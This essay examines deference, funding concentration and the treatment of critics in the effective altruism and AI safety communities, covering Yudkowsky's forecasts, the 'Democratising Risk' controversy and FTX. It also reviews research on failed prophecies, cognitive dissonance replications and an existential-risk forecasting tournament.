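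A stranger objection was that nobody should hold the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky, because if he had been right, nobody would be alive to give him credit. Someone replied with a story about a prisoner who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. After ten minutes without an explosion, the prisoner should be only about 9% sure. The objector conceded but remained uneasy. A simpler answer in this case is that people can see that nobody was close to building such machines in 2010.

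### Being original and being accurate

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that many people relied too much on Yudkowsky, but strongly disliked Garfinkel's method. He argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions about AI on record because they never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been one of the best people in the world at producing such ideas. In Ngo's view, if Yudkowsky said 90% where he should have said 45%, that would rarely change which grants a funder should make.

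Shah disagreed, because small-looking differences between high probabilities can matter a lot. Someone who puts the chance of doom from AI at 99.99% will think preventing a pandemic from killing everyone matters in only one future in 10,000, since AI will kill everyone in the rest. Someone who puts it at 50% will think it matters in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Another reader guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still make a tenfold difference compared with 50%.

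Ngo answered that people should give each serious worldview a share of their resources and follow it on the questions that matter most under that worldview, rather than borrow numbers one at a time. They might then let Yudkowsky's view shape part of the training of new researchers without giving up all the money for work on pandemics. Shah found this reasonable, but pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares. Raising the share for Yudkowsky's view from 10% to 20% would double the number of students sent to learn his approach.

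Ngo's argument is persuasive when applied to researchers, who need good ideas more than accurate percentages. Funders and career advisers need both, and originality is weak evidence of accuracy. Garfinkel noted that people can be early to a view because they are overconfident. If someone had put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50% in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have raised other people's estimates, but 50% could still have been far too high.

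People can be right and still be overconfident. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky treated the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as obviously correct. A former professional physicist wrote that these essays had increased their respect for Yudkowsky, because he kept reaching the same conclusions they had. Another reader replied that if the evidence justifies 99.9% confidence, then 99.99999% is too much, even if the interpretation is true.

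Gwern defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. Garfinkel had cited a survey of researchers at AI safety organisations, many of whom had become less worried about the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky described. Gwern wrote that those organisations would not exist without Yudkowsky, and that far more people now took the danger seriously than when he was almost alone in warning about it. Someone else thought this gave Yudkowsky too much credit. In 1998 he had argued on a mailing list that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Nick Bostrom had told him that an AI could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally.

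If Gwern is right about the field's origins, agreement within it is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its members learned the subject from one person. One reader cited Nate Soares of MIRI, whose estimate is about as high as Yudkowsky's, as a second expert who had reached the same view. Another reader raised a similar problem, doubting that Soares could have become MIRI's director if he had disagreed.

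It is hard to tell how many people were deferring. Garfinkel thought the reaction to the "death with dignity" post proved his point, because the post contained no important new arguments. A member of MIRI's staff replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before. But another reader doubted that many people had read that material, since it was badly organised and had no summary. Someone else admitted reading Yudkowsky's next long post closely mainly because he had written it, and said they would probably have ignored it if it had come from a stranger. Deference can therefore affect which arguments people hear, even if they judge each one for themselves.

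Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky often warns against excessive deference, and a MIRI staff member said that Yudkowsky expects humanity to die if its survival depends on people deferring to him. The staff member thought that Yudkowsky deserved a large share of whatever deference there was, but that effective altruists should defer much less overall and build more of their own models of the world.

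### When everyone follows the same strategy

A later post on LessWrong argued that deferring to Yudkowsky had done harm, even though its author considered him the best strategic thinker on the risk from advanced AI. In the author's view, people who wanted to prevent a catastrophe had put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI, partly because they had taken their priorities from him. The author had worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. If someone had asked why in 2016, the author would have given a long explanation of how it might help people control AI, but now wished to have said that the main reason was that Yudkowsky was working on it.

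Both answers were true, but a listener would have learned different things from them. Someone who hears ten researchers each give the long explanation will think ten people have independently found decision theory important. If nine of them say they are following Yudkowsky, the listener knows to examine Yudkowsky's reasons. The author suspected that the same thing was happening with the belief that human-level AI would arrive within a decade, which guided most spending on existential risk. Many people who held it might be unable to defend it except by saying that everyone else believed it.

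One critic asked why these people had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. The critic wrote that some of his choices had looked like obvious mistakes at the time, and that anyone planning to spend a career on the problem could have studied the main questions first. The critic thought that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had confused the two skills. The author replied that each of those questions could take a whole career, and that a young person who wants to help has to start by trusting someone.

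The author also complained that the critic was attacking a position the author did not hold. The critic admitted partly misunderstanding, but the author barred them from commenting on future posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension". The author later withdrew that description as unfair.

Another reader wondered whether the world would have been better off without the whole community, since one of its main effects seemed to be drawing talented young people into AI. The author asked who could have predicted that in 2006. If nobody could, deference is not to blame, because independent thinking would not have prevented the mistake either. The neglect of public persuasion is a more plausible example of a mistake caused by deference, because people could have tried persuasion at the time without foreseeing anything so unusual.

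## Money, insularity and the treatment of critics

People who think their movement's leaders are wrong may have a financial reason not to say so. Suppose a researcher finds a mistake in how a large foundation chooses its grants, and correcting it would make $100 million of spending 1% more useful. The correction is worth $1 million to the cause. But the foundation also pays the researcher's $80,000 salary, and the researcher sees a 10% chance of losing a year's pay by speaking up. The expected cost is only $8,000, but the researcher bears all of it, while other people get nearly all of the benefit. Many people in that position would keep quiet, even though nobody has told them to.

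The danger is greater when there are few funders. If each funder has a 10% chance of taking offence, a researcher with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all their funding. With five independent funders, that chance falls to one in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same adviser, it is again about 10%.

When people keep a criticism to themselves, others can underestimate how many share it. If ten people notice the same flaw and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it publicly, on average two will, and readers may assume the other eight disagree.

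### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private donor in AI safety. It has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Its grants for technical AI safety in 2025 were more than five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on AI projects of every kind.

Governments have also become important funders, and their funding is probably now similar in size to private funding. A tally of public grant records lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from another British agency, ARIA, and about $76 million in total from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The person who compiled it concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful because the tally includes less than $168 million from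 the main private funders for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Transformer counts from Coefficient alone. Government funding gives researchers somewhere else to apply, but public money that an institute spends on its own staff does little for an independent critic.

Many of the people who give, receive and advise on this money know each other well. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky has since said that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. He added that he was not denying that this conflict of interest affects his views.

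Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations with ties to effective altruism. METR began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. He went on to lead safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith.

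Some of the donors' money also depends on the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also invested. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If much of this money goes to AI safety, the field could become less dependent on Coefficient. But a charity that hopes for some of it has a reason not to campaign for Anthropic to stop building advanced AI, and the donors would lose money if such a campaign succeeded.

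### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

The best-documented dispute about criticism in this field began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released "Democratising Risk". The paper became a chapter in a 2024 book.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field grew out of three beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". The first is transhumanism, the belief that there is value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives. The second is total utilitarianism, the belief that we should maximize the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. The third is strong longtermism, the view that we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Not everyone in the field holds all three, but Cremer and Kemp think the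 beliefs appear throughout its best-known books and standard definitions. They found that Nick Bostrom's two main papers defining existential risk had 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers to propose an alternative had 24.

The definitions matter because they determine what researchers count as a disaster. In Bostrom's scheme, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically possible control over nature. A billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore fall in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral views that includes utilitarianism.

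They argue that a small, unrepresentative group should not rely on a single moral outlook when its advice could affect everyone, though they don't claim that an unpopular view must be false. They also worry that fear of extinction could be used to justify dangerous measures. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from how bad it would be, borrowing methods from established research on risk, recruiting from more disciplines and involving the public through deliberation.

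Cremer and Kemp's strongest point is about definitions. A researcher who wants to prevent a pandemic from killing everyone does not need to decide whether a low-technology future would be a catastrophe, and bundling the two questions puts off people who could help prevent one. Their case for more democracy is harder to assess. One reader objected that a few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races, so a minority view is not suspicious in itself. Another answered that small groups should still study how similar groups went wrong. Several people asked whether a citizens' assembly would spend much on AI or engineered viruses. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had never suggested replacing experts with citizens.

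Readers also accused Cremer and Kemp of treating Bostrom unfairly. He had written that if technology makes it very likely that someone will destroy civilisation, extreme policing and surveillance might be one of the few ways to prevent it. He said he was unsure whether technology does make this likely, and he discussed how a despot might abuse such powers. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need" for these powers. Cremer responded that what mattered was how policymakers would read Bostrom, and that he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. That is a reasonable worry about the article's influence, but it does not make their description of his view accurate.

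### What happened to the critics

Cremer's accompanying post attracted more attention than the paper itself. Cremer and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree. The post called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and said that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Many effective altruists had given careful and respectful criticism that improved the paper, but others had accused them of bad intentions. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Other people thanked the pair privately and asked not to be named.

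Funders replied within days. William MacAskill wrote that he was sorry to hear what had happened to Cremer and Kemp and offered to help people get funding for in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grant-maker promised not to hold such criticism against the two or their institutions in his decisions. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, said it wanted to pay for critiques too. Someone else wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

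A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, thought the senior scholars' fears were unfounded. Open Philanthropy had supported Cremer's institute for years, and he could not conceive of it stopping because of one paper. He could find no record of grants to Kemp's centre, and said "Open Phil can't cut funding it doesn't provide." He had spent a long time looking for proof that the movement's leaders punished critics and had found none.

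Cremer agreed with much of this. She had asked the worried scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested that it would not retaliate. But the scholars had influence over the jobs and funding of younger researchers, and they had acted on their fear. A tolerant funder can therefore still discourage criticism if people with influence over researchers' careers expect it to retaliate. Public reassurance helps only with people who believe it. The lack of known reprisals is also weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because if fear keeps most critics quiet, there will be few people to punish.

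Other readers blamed the paper itself for the hostility. One thought the main reason was that it asserted too much, covered too many subjects and ignored obvious replies. The same reader argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of arguments that are both wrong and harmful. This alarmed several people. A foundation will find an argument against its own beliefs less convincing than an outsider would, so if it refuses money only to critics it considers bad, it could easily exclude good ones. But no foundation can pay for every critique, and some unpopular papers are poor.

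Readers later learned that Émile Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked on an earlier version of the paper, and one called the failure to disclose this deceptive. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, that the collaboration had ended because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content, and that the people who pressed them not to publish had not known about it. If so, dislike of Torres cannot explain the pressure. But those people applied the pressure in private and Cremer withheld their names, so outsiders have only her account and Kemp's.

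### A small world

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published a study in 2024 of how people in AI safety form a community and produce knowledge together. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they examined four channels: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They interpreted what people do in each, rather than measuring opinions.

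They illustrate the result with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and, in the evening, reads safety papers on the same forums. At every stage, the student gets information from people who share the same basic outlook, and could meet hundreds of them without hearing a good case against it.

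Ahmed and her colleagues treat several overlapping groups as one community, although those groups disagree about a lot. They also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists, for example, also recruit students, give career advice and award each other prizes.

Transformer's reporting suggests why people find a closed circle convenient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said that applicants he already knew were much easier to judge than a "random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Many researchers therefore publish on LessWrong or share their work directly with people they know. When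 the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

When organizations handle criticism privately, critics may never hear the objections to their arguments. Michael Plant, who founded the Happier Lives Institute, had urged the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year since 2015 to give more weight to charities' effects on happiness. He said the staff's objections were vague and changed each time. In the discussion of Cremer's post, an Open Philanthropy researcher said he had looked into the same subject in 2015 and dropped it because he thought the studies were weak. He had published some notes of conversations but no report, and he and Plant had never spoken. Plant asked what evidence would change his mind. The researcher may well have been right about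 the studies, but Plant had worked on the problem for six years without a chance to answer him.

A movement can also reward agreement by treating it as a qualification. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox, Cremer recalled that by 2021 she found it exhausting to disagree with effective altruism's core assumptions. A passage discussed in a thread started by Griffes (2023) describes a draft scoring system leaked to Cremer in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested it for rating conference attendees. It gave points for being "value-aligned" and for an IQ above 120. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, and people who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations scored highest. The person behind the system told Cremer that the centre had abandoned it. One reader compared it to the databases that most charities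 keep on potential supporters. The comparison is fair for record-keeping, but a charity that rates its supporters' agreement and intelligence is also deciding whose opinions it will hear.

### Two fields with different words

Researchers can also miss criticism because it uses unfamiliar terms. People in AI safety call the study of how a model reaches its answers "interpretability", while people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions, talk about "transparency". Academics who study language have complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. An outsider may have to learn a new vocabulary before anyone takes a good objection seriously, and most outsiders are busy with other work.

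Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between the two fields. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They linked people who had written a paper together and left out anyone with only one paper, leaving a network of 4,564 authors.

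A study of safety and ethics researchers found that 83% of their collaborations stayed within one field. If two fields of equal size mixed at random, about half would. The researchers also picked pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people.

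Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. But with shuffled labels the figure is still 53%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people have many co-authors, whatever the subject. The fields also overlap more than the headline suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both.

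The study probably also misses the most isolated researchers, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of AI safety's work appears. The two fields do collaborate less than they would by chance, but people can read each other's papers without writing one together, so the study doesn't measure how often their members ignore each other's arguments.

### Secrecy

Some information is too dangerous to publish, such as an easy way to make a deadly virus. People in these movements call this an *information hazard*, and Cremer complained in the post that they apply the label to far too much. In the discussion, one reader defended secrecy with the examples of untraceable poisons and weaknesses in the control of nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that these are instructions, whereas the dispute was about arguments.

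That distinction resolves many cases, but not all. Suppose the biologist says that her secret discovery makes a pandemic far more likely and asks for $10 million to prevent it. Publishing the evidence could cause the disaster if she is right, but keeping it secret will stop others from finding her mistake if she is wrong. A funder can ask two or three independent experts to review the evidence in confidence, but they need to come from outside her circle, and she may trust few people outside it.

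In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Donors then had to judge the research mainly by how much they trusted the researchers. In 2020, MIRI announced that its main new line of work had made too little progress and that it would look for other approaches. MIRI deserves credit for reporting the failure itself, but outside researchers might have spotted the problems sooner if the work had been public.

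Companies have less noble reasons for secrecy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to clear a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its drawbacks. A reader would get too reassuring a picture from the published papers alone, and might get too frightening a picture from the work of alarmed donors alone.

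### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went into finance after MacAskill advised him that he could do more good by earning money to give away. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) reports that Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at over $25 billion, and that by June 2022 some $16.5 billion of FTX money was earmarked for effective altruist causes. He had given far less. The FTX Foundation donated $50 million in 2021, and between February and August 2022 its Future Fund made at least $18.7 million in grants for AI safety.

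The promised money was about 330 times what the foundation gave in its first year, so even people who had received nothing from Bankman-Fried had reason to stay on good terms with him. His money also reached journalists. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) disclosed that the section of the site that published it had accepted $200,000 from his family's foundation for a reporting project, which the section then put on hold.

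FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Some people had seen warning signs. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research with him, confronted him in April 2018, and that around then she and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and the grant-maker Nick Beckstead that Bankman-Fried was deceitful and unscrupulous in business. Karnofsky replied that he could not remember hearing from Mac Aulay about this and had found no sign of it in his email, though he wasn't certain it hadn't happened. Two months before the bankruptcy, a writer using the name Sven Rone warned publicly that relying on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest and that a scandal around him would damage the whole movement.

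Later inquiries looked mainly at whether anyone had broken the law or failed in a legal duty. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and announced in December 2023 that the lawyers had found no evidence that the charity's staff, project leaders or trustees knew about the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded that the trustees of the British branch had acted diligently after the collapse. Neither finding explains why warnings about Bankman-Fried's character had so little effect on how closely the movement's leaders associated with him.

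In the thread Griffes started, people argued about whether effective altruists could have known better. One commenter argued that professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank had billions at stake, examined FTX and still missed the fraud, so the typical grant recipient could hardly have done better. Griffes answered that investors had been rushing to close deals, whereas prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and known FTX's staff for years. The commenter replied that Sequoia had invested in July 2021 and so had plenty of time to notice problems.

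Both were right about different people. A student with a small grant had no way to inspect FTX's accounts and no reason to try. The leaders who had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty could have acted on them without uncovering a fraud, by asking the people who left Alameda what had happened or by not presenting him as a model for others. MacAskill acknowledged part of this shortly after the collapse, writing that FTX had gained goodwill from its association with ideas he had promoted, and that he would be ashamed if that goodwill had helped to hide a fraud. He had previously thought it "speculative and unlikely" that anyone would misuse effective altruist ideas to do harm.

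### How much self-criticism is there?

Defenders of these communities can cite a lot of published self-criticism. Cremer's post drew more than 300 comments on the movement's own forum, where Zhang and Garfinkel also published their critiques. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, included a question about the AI safety community's big mistakes. The movement has also offered prizes for criticism of it. Transformer published its attack on AI safety's insularity even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and it disclosed the funding in the article. Few companies pay for journalism that calls their employees' social circle a bubble, and former OpenAI employees describe nearly the opposite response to criticism there.

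This is good evidence that members can criticise the movement, but some criticisms are safer than others. Someone who shows that a charity used the wrong discount rate is helping it do its work and may be offered a job, while someone who says a foundation has too much power is asking the people in charge to give some of it up. *Doing EA Better*, a long critique from 2023, made the second kind of argument, and its writers stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. Nobody has compared what happens to the two kinds of critics, so it's hard to know whether that fear was justified.

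Leaders can also welcome criticism without acting on it. In a 2021 post, Cremer asked for protection for whistle-blowers, more varied sources of money and more openness about how funders make decisions. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, did not think he alone was to blame. But she thought he could easily have asked someone to work on them, and she was annoyed that he had changed his mind only after the collapse.

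## What happens when predictions are tested

A prediction with a date is harder to evade than a critic, because it either comes true or does not. The best-known account of what believers do when one fails is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter. They joined a group that expected a catastrophe, and reported that its members became more devoted after the date passed. People have since cited the story as proof that failed predictions strengthen belief, but much of it appears to be untrue.

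### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at a university health centre in Michigan, and his wife Lillian. Psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. No saucers came at any of the appointed times. Early on 21 December, Martin reported a message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

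According to the book, people who had avoided reporters now telephoned them, hoping to win converts. Festinger built his theory of *cognitive dissonance* on this. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel, and try to reduce, when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot get it back by giving up the prophecy, so he looks for a way to keep believing. Each new convert makes the belief seem more reasonable to him.

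Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, some of which had only recently become available. He concluded that its central claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. The book's argument depends on the group having hardly tried to recruit before the flood date. But Martin had been receiving messages since April telling her to spread the word, the group was planning a book, and its members pressed visiting teenagers to join. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Laughead's first announcement went to more than fifty people and that apparently none of them had published it. Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

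The psychologists also described similar events in opposite ways. In early December, a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as part of a period when the group barely recruited and the second as an example of its zeal.

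Riecken played a large part in the events of that night. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and treated him as a spiritual authority. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken confessed to losing his own faith and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as support for Festinger's theory. He went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

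The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled.

Kelly's case against the book is strong, and he has put the documents online. But he may be too quick to say that belief died. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted," which sounds more like an excuse for the prophecy than a rejection of it. The historian Aaron Gulyas, whom The Debrief interviewed for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thought that Kelly focused too much on recruiting and should have said more about how the leaders' belief in flying saucers deepened afterwards. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), an essay on the research that followed Festinger's study,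 had already criticized scholars for reducing the study to its claim about recruiting.

Kelly replies that Martin already believed in aliens before the prophecy, as did many people who never met her. The psychologists did not expect the Millerites, who had awaited Christ's return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he failed to appear, so Kelly's reply is good by the book's own standard. Gulyas's point matters more for judging a movement, because people who drop a failed date but keep the outlook that produced it have not learned much from the failure.

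### Do failed prophecies kill groups?

Even if Martin's group dissolved, other groups might behave as the book described, and several researchers have studied whether they do. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose predicted disaster did not happen found no burst of recruiting. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, found that they recruited less after a prediction failed.

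Scholars of religion nevertheless came to believe that groups usually survive failed predictions. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that outsiders exaggerate the importance of a single prediction. Members also share other beliefs, rituals and friendships that they can fall back on. They often save the prophecy by deciding that it came true invisibly. In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at the age of 64 that she would give birth to a holy child. She died without giving birth, and a follower said that God had taken the child straight to heaven. Melton reports that most of her followers stayed.

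Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) argues that groups usually end after their prophecies fail, and that earlier reviews suffered from *survivorship bias*. Suppose 100 groups make failed prophecies and 80 of them collapse within a year. Historians hear about all 20 survivors, because those groups go on publishing and recruiting, but about only 8 of the 80 that collapsed. They therefore know of 28 groups and conclude that 71% survive, when the true figure is 20%.

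Kelly also rechecked the cases and reports that, of the five groups Melton offered as examples of survival, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what became of another. A later review listed a Canadian group as a survivor, although according to the review's own source the group no longer existed.

In Kelly's review, groups did better if they based their prophecies on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than if they relied on a leader's private revelations. When a prophecy based on a text fails, members can blame their own reading of it, but when a leader's revelation fails, they have to doubt the leader. If this pattern holds outside religion, a movement that relies on published arguments and established sciences should survive a wrong date more easily than one that relies on its founder. Survival doesn't show that a movement is honest, though,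 because its members may have found a good excuse instead of correcting a mistake.

Defenders of Festinger's theory say that Kelly's findings do not refute it. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a blog post that the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote in reply to a magazine article on the controversy, points out that the theory never said that belief always intensifies or that the effect is permanent. The original book set out five conditions for belief to intensify. The post also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine later expressed stronger belief in his divinity.

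### Testing dissonance in 39 laboratories

Support for the theory has to come from such experiments, and one of the standard designs has done poorly in a large test. In this design, students write arguments for something they oppose. Some are told they must, while others are reminded that they are free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more to match what they wrote, because they have no excuse for writing it.

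Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to argue in writing for higher tuition fees. The 1983 study they repeated had ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the new study, students who felt free to refuse moved 1.00 point towards the policy on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.97 for students with less choice and 0.47 for students who wrote about something else.

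Writing the arguments therefore changed opinions a little, but freedom to refuse made no difference. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, but those who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory would predict. Vaidis and colleagues mention that the students may just have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. That would fit the study of competitive debaters, who came to believe in the side they were randomly assigned.

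Critics replied that the students given less choice still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Two reanalyses also found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that nine earlier studies had reported the effect even though their low-choice groups felt freer than the low-choice students in this study. They added that people with strong opinions may feel less free to write the essay and also be less likely to change their minds, which would produce the pattern in the reanalyses without dissonance. They agreed that they had tested only one design and had not disproved the theory.

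People probably do sometimes explain away evidence against beliefs they have made sacrifices for. But anyone who predicts that a movement will become *more* fervent after a failure needs evidence from that movement, because the most famous case doesn't show this effect, and it is uncertain in general.

### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

Paul Ehrlich, a secular forecaster, came closer to the behaviour Festinger described. He announced in *The Population Bomb* that nothing could prevent mass starvation in the 1970s. It never came, although the world's population has more than doubled since. Ehrlich later said that the book's detailed stories of disaster were scenarios rather than predictions. That is a fair description of the stories, but his claim about the 1970s was a prediction. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it was much too optimistic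 about the future.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make raw materials cheaper. In 1980 Simon offered to bet on any materials Ehrlich liked, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

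Simon's supporters thought his win settled the argument, but he had been lucky with the timing. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages and inflation. When economists later checked the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. A single bet on five prices is weak evidence about whether the world is running out of resources, and even weaker evidence about whether population growth will cause a disaster.

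In the 1990s, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and thought that most of the proposed trends could get worse while human life improved. Ehrlich wanted to bet on early signs of a catastrophe that might take decades to arrive, but Simon did not accept that the trends were signs of one.

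### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was much larger than two-person, single-question bets like Simon's. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. From June to October they estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. They could earn money by writing persuasively and by predicting the other participants' answers well.

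The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3% and 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much about nuclear war as about AI. Experts on AI rated extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and experts on nuclear war rated extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely (0.55% against 0.074%). People often describe the dispute as one about AI, where the gap was largest in percentage points. But participants who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from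 a general view of how fragile the world is and that arguments about AI would not have resolved that part.

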